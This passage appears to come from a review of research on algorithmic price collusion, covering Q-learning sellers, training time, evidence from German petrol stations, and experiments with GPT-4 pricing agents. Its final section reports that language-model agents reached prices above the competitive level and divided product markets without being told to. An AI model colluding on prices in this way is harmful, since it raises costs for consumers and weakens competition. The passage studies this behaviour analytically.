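The coupling can also break if one seller's estimate for charging 2 falls below 0.625 during a price war. That seller then has no reason to return to 2, and both end up charging 0.5. Banchio and Mantegazza's main formulas exclude this divergence by assuming that both sellers start with identical estimates and that updates are very small. Xu and Zhao tested the predictions with ordinary Q-learners that rarely explored. At α = 0.05, cooperation appeared only when the reward for exploiting a cooperator was at most about 12.5% higher than the reward for mutual cooperation. At α = 0.005, the limit was about 6%. The smaller α, which gives a longer memory of past rewards,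 therefore made cooperation harder to sustain, even though smaller updates should have brought the simulations closer to the theory.

Estimates can become linked only if the same sellers keep meeting. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) supports this with a randomised experiment in which agents learned higher prices when they kept the same partner, even when retaliation was impossible.

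### Training time and starting values

Calvano and colleagues' simulated sellers typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and often about a million. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, according to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026). At that pace, a million rounds would take about 114 years.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before learning is complete, and that firms can train their software in simulations first. But a seller trained with one rival may not collude with another, because it has mostly learned how to deal with that particular rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different runs, profit gains fell from 85% to about 20%. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the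 test without further learning, and prices fell most of the way to the competitive level.

Frick sped up learning by using deep reinforcement learning, in which each update also changes the estimates for similar prices. Pairs of sellers using this method could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly price changes. In 36% of the tests, punishment made a one-round deviation unprofitable. Punishment did so far more reliably in Calvano and colleagues' simulations, but in Frick's remaining tests the gain from deviating was usually tiny.

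Starting values may also cause high prices. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, profit gains stayed above 70% for every set of initial estimates they tried, but sellers that started with very high estimates and never explored colluded almost perfectly. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes also found high prices among sellers that always chose the price with the highest estimate. Such sellers try new prices only because their initial estimates are too high, and they can stop before finding the best reply. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that collusion can be "spurious" in this sense. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021), they argued that sellers that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The later finding that longer deviations are profitable weakens this argument, because those sellers had also explored at random.

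### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but there is no public record of which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden, lasting changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it reacted to rivals. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became available.

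Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy the software because it expects local competition to change, in which case its margins would have changed anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which are less likely to depend on conditions around a single station.

Adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues gave these estimates:

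| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Stations with local competitors, on average | up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | no change |
| Two stations, both adopt | up 28% |

The software seems to have raised margins by weakening competition. Stations without competitors did not benefit, nor did stations that adopted it when their competitors had not, though both should have if the software only predicted demand better. Margins also rose gradually over a couple of years, which is consistent with the algorithms learning. But the estimates depend on identifying the adopters correctly, and any errors would affect the comparison between markets with one adopter and markets with two.

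These data can't show what the algorithms remember. Fast reactions suggest that the software observes rivals' prices, but they don't show how many past prices it uses or how much weight it gives to old profits. The higher margins could come from sellers that punish price cuts or from sellers with linked estimates. They could also come from a fixed rule that learns nothing but quickly matches every price cut, because rivals would gain little by undercutting it. A gradual rise in margins doesn't prove that the software learned, since managers may have adjusted its settings over time.

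Price data alone may never distinguish punishment from linked estimates, because either can lead to a price war. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities could demand the software and test it in a simulated market. The authorities could then change its record of prices and its learning rate separately, which is impossible with only a station's price history.

### Language models as price setters

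Language models can set prices without long training in a market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in a market like Calvano and colleagues'. The agents saw prices, sales and profits from up to 100 past rounds, along with their own notes. They couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they soon reached prices above the competitive level.

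Small changes in the instructions affected prices. Prices were higher when the prompt included a warning against undermining profitability than when it included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Concerns about price wars in the agents' written plans also contributed to higher prices. Some of this caution probably comes from text about business in the model's training data, so a short run of high prices isn't evidence that the agents learned to collude from their profits.

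Language models can also avoid competing by selling different products. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which firms run by language models with persistent memory divided several product markets among themselves without communicating directly.

Sellers in Fish and colleagues' market set high prices even with a long record of past rounds, whereas Liu and colleagues found that long histories often reduced cooperation. The studies used different models and games, which may explain the different results, but the content of the records may also matter, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with invented rounds. Researchers could test this by showing the same sellers either 2 or 100 past rounds, once after a period of high prices and once after a price war.
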